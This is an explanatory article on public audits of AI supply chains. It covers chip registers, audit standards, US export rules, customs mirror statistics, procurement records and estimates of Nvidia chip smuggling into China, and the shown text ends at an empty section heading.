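# Public audits of AI supply chains: chips, model and code repositories, and training data

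## What is being audited, and what an audit has to show

Building an AI system takes chips, code, data and, very often, an earlier model that someone else trained. These inputs, and the firms that supply them, form the AI supply chain. A public audit of that chain, usually run or ordered by a state, examines who bought the chips and where they are, what users run on them, which models and code developers have published, and what data went into the models. No state yet audits the whole chain. Export controls, product law and procurement rules cover parts of it, and audits of the rest exist only in bills, treaty drafts and research proposals.

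The scope of the AI supply chain is unsettled. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a June issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls defining it "a pressing challenge for policymakers" because a very broad definition dilutes priorities and a narrow one misses risks. Brackett recommends that the US government state which components each of its AI initiatives covers. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, counts seven components under "data" alone, including training data, testing data and model weights, and warns that policymakers tend to focus on one at a time. Auditors cannot check that an inventory is complete until someone has decided what belongs on it. For example, US export rules cover the RTX 4090, according to NVIDIA's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), but an inventory of data-centre processors would omit it because it is a gaming card.

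### From chip designer to data centre

The Nvidia H100 is an AI chip, a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Analysts often express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. The NVIDIA report names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries, which produce the silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the finished product.

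A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain up to the packaging stage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan and roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging with TSMC. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and a single company supplies about 86 percent of AI chips. Counting new AI chips would therefore require output records from only a few plants, which is why proposals for international limits on AI tend to start there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor the H100 belongs to.) Notes accompanying the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggest beginning with memory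 production and the fabrication of processor dies, but acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

After packaging, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro fit the chips into racks along with thousands of cheaper parts. This work takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, describes this segment as much harder to trace. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the first buyer Nvidia records may be several transactions away from the firm that ends up using the chip. This creates opportunities for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, owner or use other than the one declared or licensed. The usual proposed remedy is a chip register, an official record of each AI chip,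 its owner, its location and every transfer.

A chip's arrival at a data centre, its last stop, doesn't show whether it is in use or who is using it. A shortage of switches, optical parts or cooling can hold up a cluster after the GPUs have arrived (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*), and an outside observer can't easily distinguish a chip still in its crate from one that has been diverted. The owner and the user are also often different firms, because anyone who wants to use an AI chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced AI chips to other companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle,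 2026, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*). A record listing the buyer as a "US company" could therefore be accurate on the day of sale but give an export-control officer little information about who later holds or uses the chips.

### From training run to finished product

Inside the data centre, a developer uses the chip in a training run, alongside tens of thousands of others if the model is advanced. The run feeds data through a learning algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model. Compute is the computing power this takes, or the amount of calculation, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The run produces the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which together with the code make up a working model.

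Some companies keep their models' weights secret, while others upload them to a repository, a public website that stores and distributes models, datasets or code, such as Hugging Face or GitHub. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. Other developers train it further for their own purposes and upload the results. The record of which earlier models a model derives from is its lineage. Firms at the end of the supply chain sell products that use these models. Brackett reports that Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have all built open Chinese models into their AI offerings. A customer could learn which models a product uses from a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software, models and datasets inside a system, if the seller supplied one.

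Chips and model weights need different kinds of audits because a chip can be in only one place at a time, while published weights can be copied thousands of times, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" and trained models "low" on both how easily outsiders can detect them and how easily outsiders can measure them. An auditor can, however, download and examine open weights without asking permission. The weights don't contain the training data in readable form, so an auditor of that data needs the developer's own records or has to fall back on membership inference, which means testing a finished model to judge whether a given text or image was in its training data.

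### Claim, standard, evidence, examiner

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the shared standard of national audit offices, describes an audit as a systematic and objective process of gathering and evaluating evidence to determine whether "information or actual conditions conform to established criteria". An audit therefore needs a claim (a company declares that 1,000 licensed chips are in a certain building), criteria to check the claim against (the terms of the licence), evidence, and an examiner independent of the company. Either the company or the auditor can do the measuring. INTOSAI calls the audit an attestation engagement when, for example, a regulator checks a cloud provider's own chip inventory, and direct reporting when the regulator counts the chips on site and compiles a new inventory.

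*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or company. The audits it proposes include both. Supply-chain auditing is mostly verification. For example, an auditor checks whether a training-compute figure is right, without assessing whether the resulting model is dangerous.

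*AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which sets the rules for auditors of US public companies, ranks evidence by reliability. It places what auditors obtain directly above what reaches them second-hand, knowledgeable outside sources above a company's internal ones, and original documents above copies. It also cautions that observing a process yields evidence only about that moment, and that people may act differently while someone watches. A count of the chips in a building, for example, doesn't show that they are still there the next day.

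Auditors can easily lose their independence, so Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. The same concern applies to chip audits. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 smuggled servers and a firm's announcement of an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The value of such an audit depends on who counts the GPUs, who pays for the count and who sees the result.

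The standard an audit applies depends on its purpose. An export-control audit checks compliance with the licence and the rules behind it. US rules take into account the country of the buyer's ultimate parent company, and a February 2026 licence for small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips also required an inspection in the United States before any shipment to Chinese customers. A software security audit checks whether anyone has tampered with a component, for example by poisoning the training data. Audits under safety rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, examine how developers build and test their models. Audits under copyright and privacy law check whose works and personal details went into the training data. An arms-control-style agreement would limit chips or training runs, and audits would have to show that every party was keeping to those limits. The same data centre could meet some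 of these standards and fail others.

No audit delivers certainty. INTOSAI distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor states that the subject does or does not comply, from limited assurance, where the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest non-compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

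### Existence, completeness and accuracy

Auditors of company accounts divide the claims in a balance sheet into several kinds, and two of them apply directly to AI supply chains. To test existence, auditors check whether the things a company declared are really there. To test completeness, they check whether the company has anything it did not declare. Supply chain auditors also need to test accuracy, which means checking that the recorded owner, use and contents are correct. If a chip is at its recorded location but is rented to a company not listed in the register, the audit would confirm that the chip exists but find its record inaccurate.

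Completeness is the hardest to show. Suppose a company declares 1,000 chips and 50 of them are missing. An inspector who looks for 60 chips picked at random from the list has about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Now suppose all 1,000 are present, but the company keeps another 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse. The inspector could check all 1,000 entries and find every one in order, because the hidden chips are not on the list.

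PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, makes the same point about accounts and recommends sampling from a source that would include the omitted items. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from the shipping documents, and an inspector looking for unrecorded chips could similarly start from the seller's delivery records. If those show 1,200 chips going to the company, tracing a random 20 of them to the declared list has about a 97 percent chance of exposing the gap.

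But the seller's records may also be incomplete, or the company may have bought the 200 second-hand from someone else. The inspector can keep moving up the chain, to the distributor, the server maker and the packaging plant, but can stop only at a stage with so few producers that little goes unrecorded. This is the best argument for registering chips as they leave the packaging plant. Random checks could then find diverted chips, because they would be on the register but missing when inspectors looked for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of this sort and argues that inspectors would not need to check every chip, because a frontier training run takes so many. The register would still miss chips sold before it opened and chips made in a secret factory. To find unregistered factories, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements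 About AI Development* (2025) suggests using satellites and human sources.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, the IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. Cooperation mattered a great deal. The IAEA contrasted South Africa, which cooperated closely through a long and eventually successful process, with North Korea, which cooperated less as problems surfaced. The agency wrote that it could not draw any conclusion about whether North Korea's initial report was complete.

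### Three meanings of "public audit"

In the strictest sense, a public audit is an audit by a state body. National audit offices are state bodies, but they usually audit government. Such an office would be more likely to examine the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, than a chip buyer. Inspecting the buyer is the job of BIS or another regulator with the legal power to do so.

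A state can also order an audit and leave the work to private firms. The model is company accounts, which private accountants audit under rules written by the PCAOB and approved by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility. As with company accounts, the company being audited often pays the auditor, which is a familiar weakness of this arrangement.

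In the loosest sense, an auditor is anyone who works from records that outsiders can obtain. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) is an example from journalism. Such work can be surprisingly complete, because an outsider does not start from the company's own list. But it cannot show that anyone is compliant, because a search of procurement records may turn up nothing only because the buyer left no record. Brundage and colleagues similarly find assessments of AI developers based on public information valuable but insufficient.

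The evidence available, and the question most worth asking, change from one stage of the chain to the next.

| Stage | Main question | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Which chips do the rules cover? | Published specifications, such as processing performance and memory bandwidth |
| Foundry and memory plants | Does output match what the plants declare? (completeness) | Production records; satellite images and other intelligence on undeclared plants |
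| Packaging plant | How many finished chips left, and for whom? (completeness) | Output and shipping records of very few firms |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which servers? (accuracy) | Assembly and test records, spread over many firms and countries |
| Distributor | Who bought the chips, and did they sell them on? (accuracy) | Invoices, export licences, customs and procurement records |
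| Data centre | Are the chips there, and who is using them? (existence, accuracy) | Physical counts, rental contracts, power use |
| Training run | What did the chips compute, and how much? (accuracy) | Operators' logs, developers' reports |
| Training data | Whose works and personal data went in? (completeness, accuracy) | Developers' records, membership inference |
| Weights and repository | What has the developer published, and what does it derive from? (accuracy) | The files themselves, accompanying documentation, lineage records |
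| Firms that build on the model | Which models and software are inside the product? (completeness) | Bills of materials, tests of the product |

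## Registers of chip sales and transfers

A chip register would work much like a national vehicle register. Each AI chip would get an identifier at the factory, and its owners would report what happens to it until they scrap it. The detailed designs so far come from researchers and share most of their steps.

The manufacturer starts by giving the chip a unique identifier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes burning a number into the chip so that nobody can change it. Sastry and colleagues consider the best method an open question, because the identifier must be cheap and not damage the chip. They mention physically unclonable functions, which turn a device's physical quirks into a fingerprint. A serial number on the casing would cost less, but smugglers could file it off or copy it.

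From then on, the register depends on reports. At each sale, the seller submits the identifiers, the date, the buyer and the delivery address. The buyer should confirm receipt separately, because otherwise a dishonest seller could name a customer who never received anything. A resale requires the same two reports. An owner who moves chips to another building reports the new address. If a chip fails, the owner reports the failure and whether the chip went back to the manufacturer, who may send a replacement with a different identifier. Retirement requires proof of destruction, because otherwise owners could write off working chips and sell them. An auditor periodically compares the records with the chips on site.

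### Three versions of the register

Shavit's "chip owner directory" is part of a plan for catching forbidden training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and examine logs of what those chips had computed, so they would need a full list of chips. Governments would therefore start tracking chips before they were finished, by monitoring the fabrication plants (fewer than two dozen could make suitable chips in 2023) and following each silicon wafer through cutting and packaging. If wafers or unfinished chips disappeared, the firm that last held them would be responsible. Once a finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner, who would have to report resales and damage. Governments would investigate any owner who claimed to have lost a large number of chips.

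The international registry that Sastry and colleagues describe has the broader purpose of showing governments how much compute each company or country has. Producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and decide who is liable. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could secretly build a plant to make unregistered "ghost chips" near the state of the art. A known plant might under-report its output, though, so they suggest putting instruments on its machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. They also warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the registry.

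*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the register as groundwork for a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that ignored international AI safeguards would lose access to the best chips. The register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up, but it would leave out the distributors and resellers, who handle the chips at the stage when they are most easily diverted. A later phase would add random audits and a chain of custody, which is a record of who was responsible for each chip at each point. If someone diverted a chip, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. Shavit applies this rule to chips on their way to the final owner, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would apply it for the chip's whole life. A distributor who forgot to record a sale would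 remain responsible for the chips, so every firm in the chain would have a strong reason to report promptly.

### Balancing the books

An auditor who visits an owner needs to know how many chips to expect. The sum is simple:

opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements = expected stock

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 40,000 registered chips. It receives 12,000, transfers 5,000 to other owners and retires 1,000. The auditor should find 46,000 chips at the end of the year. If the auditor counts 45,200, then 800 chips, or 1.7 percent of the expected stock, are unaccounted for.

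Eight hundred chips could be enough to exceed a US licensing threshold. Since November 2026, US exporters have needed a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equal to about 760 H100s.

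But the gap may have an innocent explanation. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, so a late delivery of 100 servers would account for all 800 chips if the supplier recorded the shipment on 30 December and the truck arrived on 3 January. The company may have returned faulty chips to the manufacturer without reporting the transfer, or scrapped old ones before the paperwork went through. A distributor and a server maker may both have reported the same delivery, which would inflate the receipts. Some products contain two processor dies in one package, so counting dies gives twice the number that counting packages does. The auditors may also have missed a storeroom of spares, or a rack that was switched off when they scanned the network.

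To tell these apart, auditors have to match identifiers as well as totals. If the 800 missing identifiers all appear on one delivery note from late December, auditors can explain the gap in an afternoon. If the missing chips came from dozens of servers and have no shipping records, diversion is a more likely explanation. Matching identifiers also exposes substitutions, such as when a company that has illegally sold 800 chips borrows 800 from another firm for the week of the audit to bring its total back to 46,000.

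The calculation can't reveal a false starting figure, so a company with undeclared chips could balance its books every year.

Checking all 46,000 chips would be slow, so auditors would probably take a sample. With 800 missing, a random sample of 500 entries from the register would include about nine missing chips on average. That would be enough to show that something is wrong, but the estimate for the whole company could easily fall anywhere from about 300 to 1,300 by chance. The auditors would then need a full count to learn which chips had gone. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress is considering as part of the annual defence bill, lists periodic "audits or inventories" at the buyer's site as one acceptable safeguard (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

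### Finding out who the buyer is

Making the last recorded owner responsible does little good if that owner is a shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business. Its directors can close it, leaving the regulator with nobody to fine. A dishonest distributor might even report a sale to a shell company to pass on the responsibility. One remedy would be to keep the seller responsible until the buyer has passed an identity check.

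An ownership check starts with the buyer's registered name, company number and address. The seller or regulator uses the company's filings to identify its directors and shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, they look that company up too, and continue until they reach individuals or a parent company that nobody else controls. They then compare every name with official lists, above all the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters use specialised platforms for this work, and describes such checks as an effective way to detect concealed ownership.

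A register of chip sales won't always reveal who ultimately owns a buyer. For example, a company in Singapore might order 2,000 chips, and its only shareholder might be a company on a Caribbean island. If the island doesn't publish shareholder records, auditors can't trace the ownership any further. Even where records are public, the person named in them may be a nominee, who holds the shares on someone else's behalf.

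Sellers can also check whether an order makes sense by comparing the customer's declared use with public evidence of its line of business, as Avellar suggests. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that, over six months, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company might want some AI chips for research, but orders on that scale should prompt a seller to ask where the company's data centre is.

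According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist want chip companies to take further steps, such as verifying customers' addresses, forbidding resale by contract and regularly auditing distributors' sales data. BIS would periodically verify that companies were doing this and, if necessary, look at records of past customer checks. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that such voluntary measures will work only if companies support them and carry them out well.

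Some of this is now compulsory. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that contains the computing threshold, requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate whether anyone in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A separate rule would extend Entity List controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it through 10 January 2027. In the meantime, a listed company can set up an unlisted affiliate that those controls don't cover, although an exporter of AI chips would still have to consider where the affiliate's ultimate parent is based.

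Even a thorough check can be out of date the day after the sale. The buyer may resell the chips, rent them out, or be acquired by another company. In an acquisition, no chip changes hands, so nobody files a transfer report, and the register still lists the correct owner and address. The register would show the acquisition only if owners also had to report changes in their own ownership.

Avellar therefore treats customer checks as a screen before export and says exporters can't use them for ongoing monitoring. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, similarly compare checking buyers to withholding tax from wages, which prevents some violations in advance, and auditing the supply chain to a later tax audit, which looks for the rest. The November rule does cover later changes. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre starts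 serving Chinese companies above the threshold, the licence requirement applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. But BIS can enforce this only if it finds out about the change.

### Old chips, resold servers and small buyers

Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, when Shavit warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them or fit them with new security features. Many more are in use now. Governments could ask owners to declare their chips in a new register and compare the answers with manufacturers' sales records, but smugglers would not declare theirs. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

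Shavit replies that old chips gradually matter less as faster ones replace them. Until then, inspectors can't rule out secret training runs small enough to be done on the unregistered chips. A register that opened tomorrow would help investigators trace new sales almost immediately, but it would take years before anyone could use it to show that nobody had a large hidden cluster.

Chips inside servers are hard to track in practice because a server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run and then follow the sealed crates to their destination, a method it calls expensive and open to abuse. This would not be feasible for millions of chips.

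A register could make the job easier by having the server maker record which chips it put in each server. A reseller could then scan one label to transfer all eight chips at once. Repairs would make the record inaccurate unless technicians logged every swap. Software can also list the chips in a working server. But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that he and his colleagues had assessed such inventory tools and judged them not secure enough. An auditor who accepted a list from this software without seeing the servers would be trusting the owner to report honestly.

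Better records of chip sales and transfers can't always show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The register entry could look the same in both cases. The register would still be useful, since investigators need to know who owns a server before they can ask who rents it.

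Individuals and small laboratories also buy AI chips, and most proposed registers would exempt them. Shavit would do so as long as they account for a small fraction of all chips, and Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the rules to certain chips or quantities to protect privacy. Smugglers could exploit an exemption by splitting their orders. If the rules exempted orders of fewer than eight chips, someone who wanted 1,000 could place 143 orders of seven. To prevent this, a register could add up related orders, as US tax law does with cash payments. Businesses must report payments of more than $10,000, as Sastry and colleagues mention, and the limit applies to the total of related transactions. The manufacturer would still have registered every chip, so officials could also see how many had gone to exempt buyers in total, and lower the limit if the number grew suspiciously large.

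### Chips from outside the register's jurisdiction

The United States could register most new AI chips with the help of only a few companies. Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated a possible US register in 2024, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of high-end AI chip sales above 95 percent. Most other designers of such chips keep them and sell cloud access. These chips would need registering too, but they are transferred less often.

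Chip transfers outside the US are harder to track. When Convergence Analysis studied the issue, the US government had no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a transfer between them. To do so, it would have needed to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused from American supply chains. The group expected US allies to object to this as overreach.

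BIS has since taken a step in that direction. Its November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports the transaction. A Malaysian distributor that used this exemption to supply the local branch of an American company would have to report to BIS. The rule gives BIS licence applications or reports for many transfers in these five countries, but this is far less than a worldwide register would cover.

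The rule also covers companies that design chips in one country and have them made in another. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a restricted country. US rules therefore reach a Chinese designer that wants to use a Taiwanese foundry.

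A Chinese designer that uses a Chinese foundry is much harder for a US-led register to cover. In January, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expected Chinese plants to make the equivalent in computing power of fewer than 450,000 Nvidia H200 chips during the year. That could still be several hundred thousand, and none would appear in the register unless China agreed to report them.

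## Tracing chip purchases through trade and procurement records

Without a chip register, investigators have to rely on records made for other purposes. Customs offices log shipments, public universities publish contracts, and prosecutors describe smuggling schemes in indictments. Researchers and journalists have used all three to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

### Two records of the same shipment

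When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists call the comparison of these two sets of figures mirror statistics. A large gap means one side is wrong or the two are counting different things. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports such a gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis in September 2026, says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

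Smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs, because Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US AI chips since 2025, while selling the chips inside China is legal. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). AP's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case in October, in which the paperwork listed "electric components". Both shipments were bound for other places in Asia. If they had got through, Malaysia's statistics would have shown parts instead of servers. If the buyers had then declared servers to Chinese customs, the two countries' figures would have differed.

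Lawful trade can also produce mismatches between countries' trade figures. Customs offices sort goods by product code, and the broad heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as AI servers. Narrower codes exist, but officers in two countries may still classify the same machine differently. Re-exports cause further mismatches. A Malaysian factory might sell servers to a warehouse in Hong Kong, which then sends them on to Shenzhen. Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong, while China may record an import from Malaysia because import statistics usually go by where the goods were made.

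Differences in valuation and timing are far too small to explain the $3.2 billion gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually don't, but a 10 percent difference on $0.6 billion is only $60 million. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would count only on the Chinese side, but these imports averaged only about $160 million a month. Product codes and re-exports might explain the gap, so an analyst would want to check Malaysia's other export figures. A matching rise in servers sent to Hong Kong would suggest re-exports. A matching rise in computer parts would be harder to interpret, because an honest difference in classification and a false label would produce the same totals.

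The figures for Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, but the servers could have been for Malaysian data centres or on their way to China.

Records of individual shipments give better leads because they identify companies. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, used them to find six shipments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, destined for two Chinese companies. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. This method misses careful smugglers because they don't describe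 their goods honestly.

### What a contract proves

The C4ADS study describes three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. The first is shipment through Asian intermediaries, which C4ADS found in trade data. The second is through companies with opaque ownership. C4ADS used corporate records to examine Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The third is direct purchase by Chinese universities and research institutes, which C4ADS found in procurement contracts.

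C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, counted the restricted chips named in them, and investigated the buyers and sellers. It found at least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

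In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, ordered four A100s for a "communications management platform". The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. That is enough for an export-control officer to ask questions about the supplier, but it doesn't show that anyone broke US law. The United States has restricted A100 exports to China only since October 2022, so the supplier may have been selling old stock that entered China legally. It may also have failed to deliver the chips. Unless the paperwork includes serial numbers, nobody can trace the chips back to whoever exported them.

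Another entry on the C4ADS list, for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s at Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender, which shows only that a buyer wants chips. An award shows that a supplier has promised them, but an auditor would need a delivery record or a visit to the building to show that they arrived.

The distinction between attempted and completed purchases matters for claims about the Chinese military. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times report on 3,800 such records, counts about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware, some of which may have failed. Even when a purchase is completed, the supply route can remain unknown. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese universities with military links bought Super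 Micro servers*, reported that four universities had bought servers with restricted chips, but could not say how the sellers had obtained them.

C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips. The study covered about six months and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Official data also conceal some buyers' names, which according to The Wire China generally indicates a sensitive state-controlled organisation. Private companies are probably the larger omission, because they don't usually have to publish their purchases, so a technology firm could buy 10,000 smuggled chips without appearing in any public tender.

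### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI started with allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the itemised total: a US prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro (141,000) and the Megaspeed case (111,000). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as an alleged diversion, but its model allows that none of them may have gone to China.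 The number of chips that reached China could be lower than the alleged total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have arrived.

The next step is to guess how much smuggling went undetected, and this guess is the main reason the range is so wide. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, and investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if they have found 10 percent, and just under 190,000 if they have found 80 percent. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although one of its footnotes puts the upper end at 60 percent.

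Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It also argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. This argument is good for large, long-running schemes but weaker for someone who moves a few hundred chips once.

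Epoch AI made a second estimate from the market inside China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled up the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates share some cases. Averaging them also automatically narrows the interval, so the combined range looks more certain than either estimate alone.

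The dealer model follows earlier work by Grunewald and Fist. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled two kinds of smuggler. One uses shell companies to re-export small lots bought from resellers. The other sets up a real cloud company as a front, orders directly from chip or server makers, and re-exports part of the delivery. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips it does not yet have, and several dealers can advertise the same chips.

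Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
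| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and it counts a B200 as more than two H100s. Both later estimates also draw on the CNAS one. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. If Grunewald and Fist were badly wrong about the number of dealers or the size of their orders, the later estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

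### What prosecutions reveal

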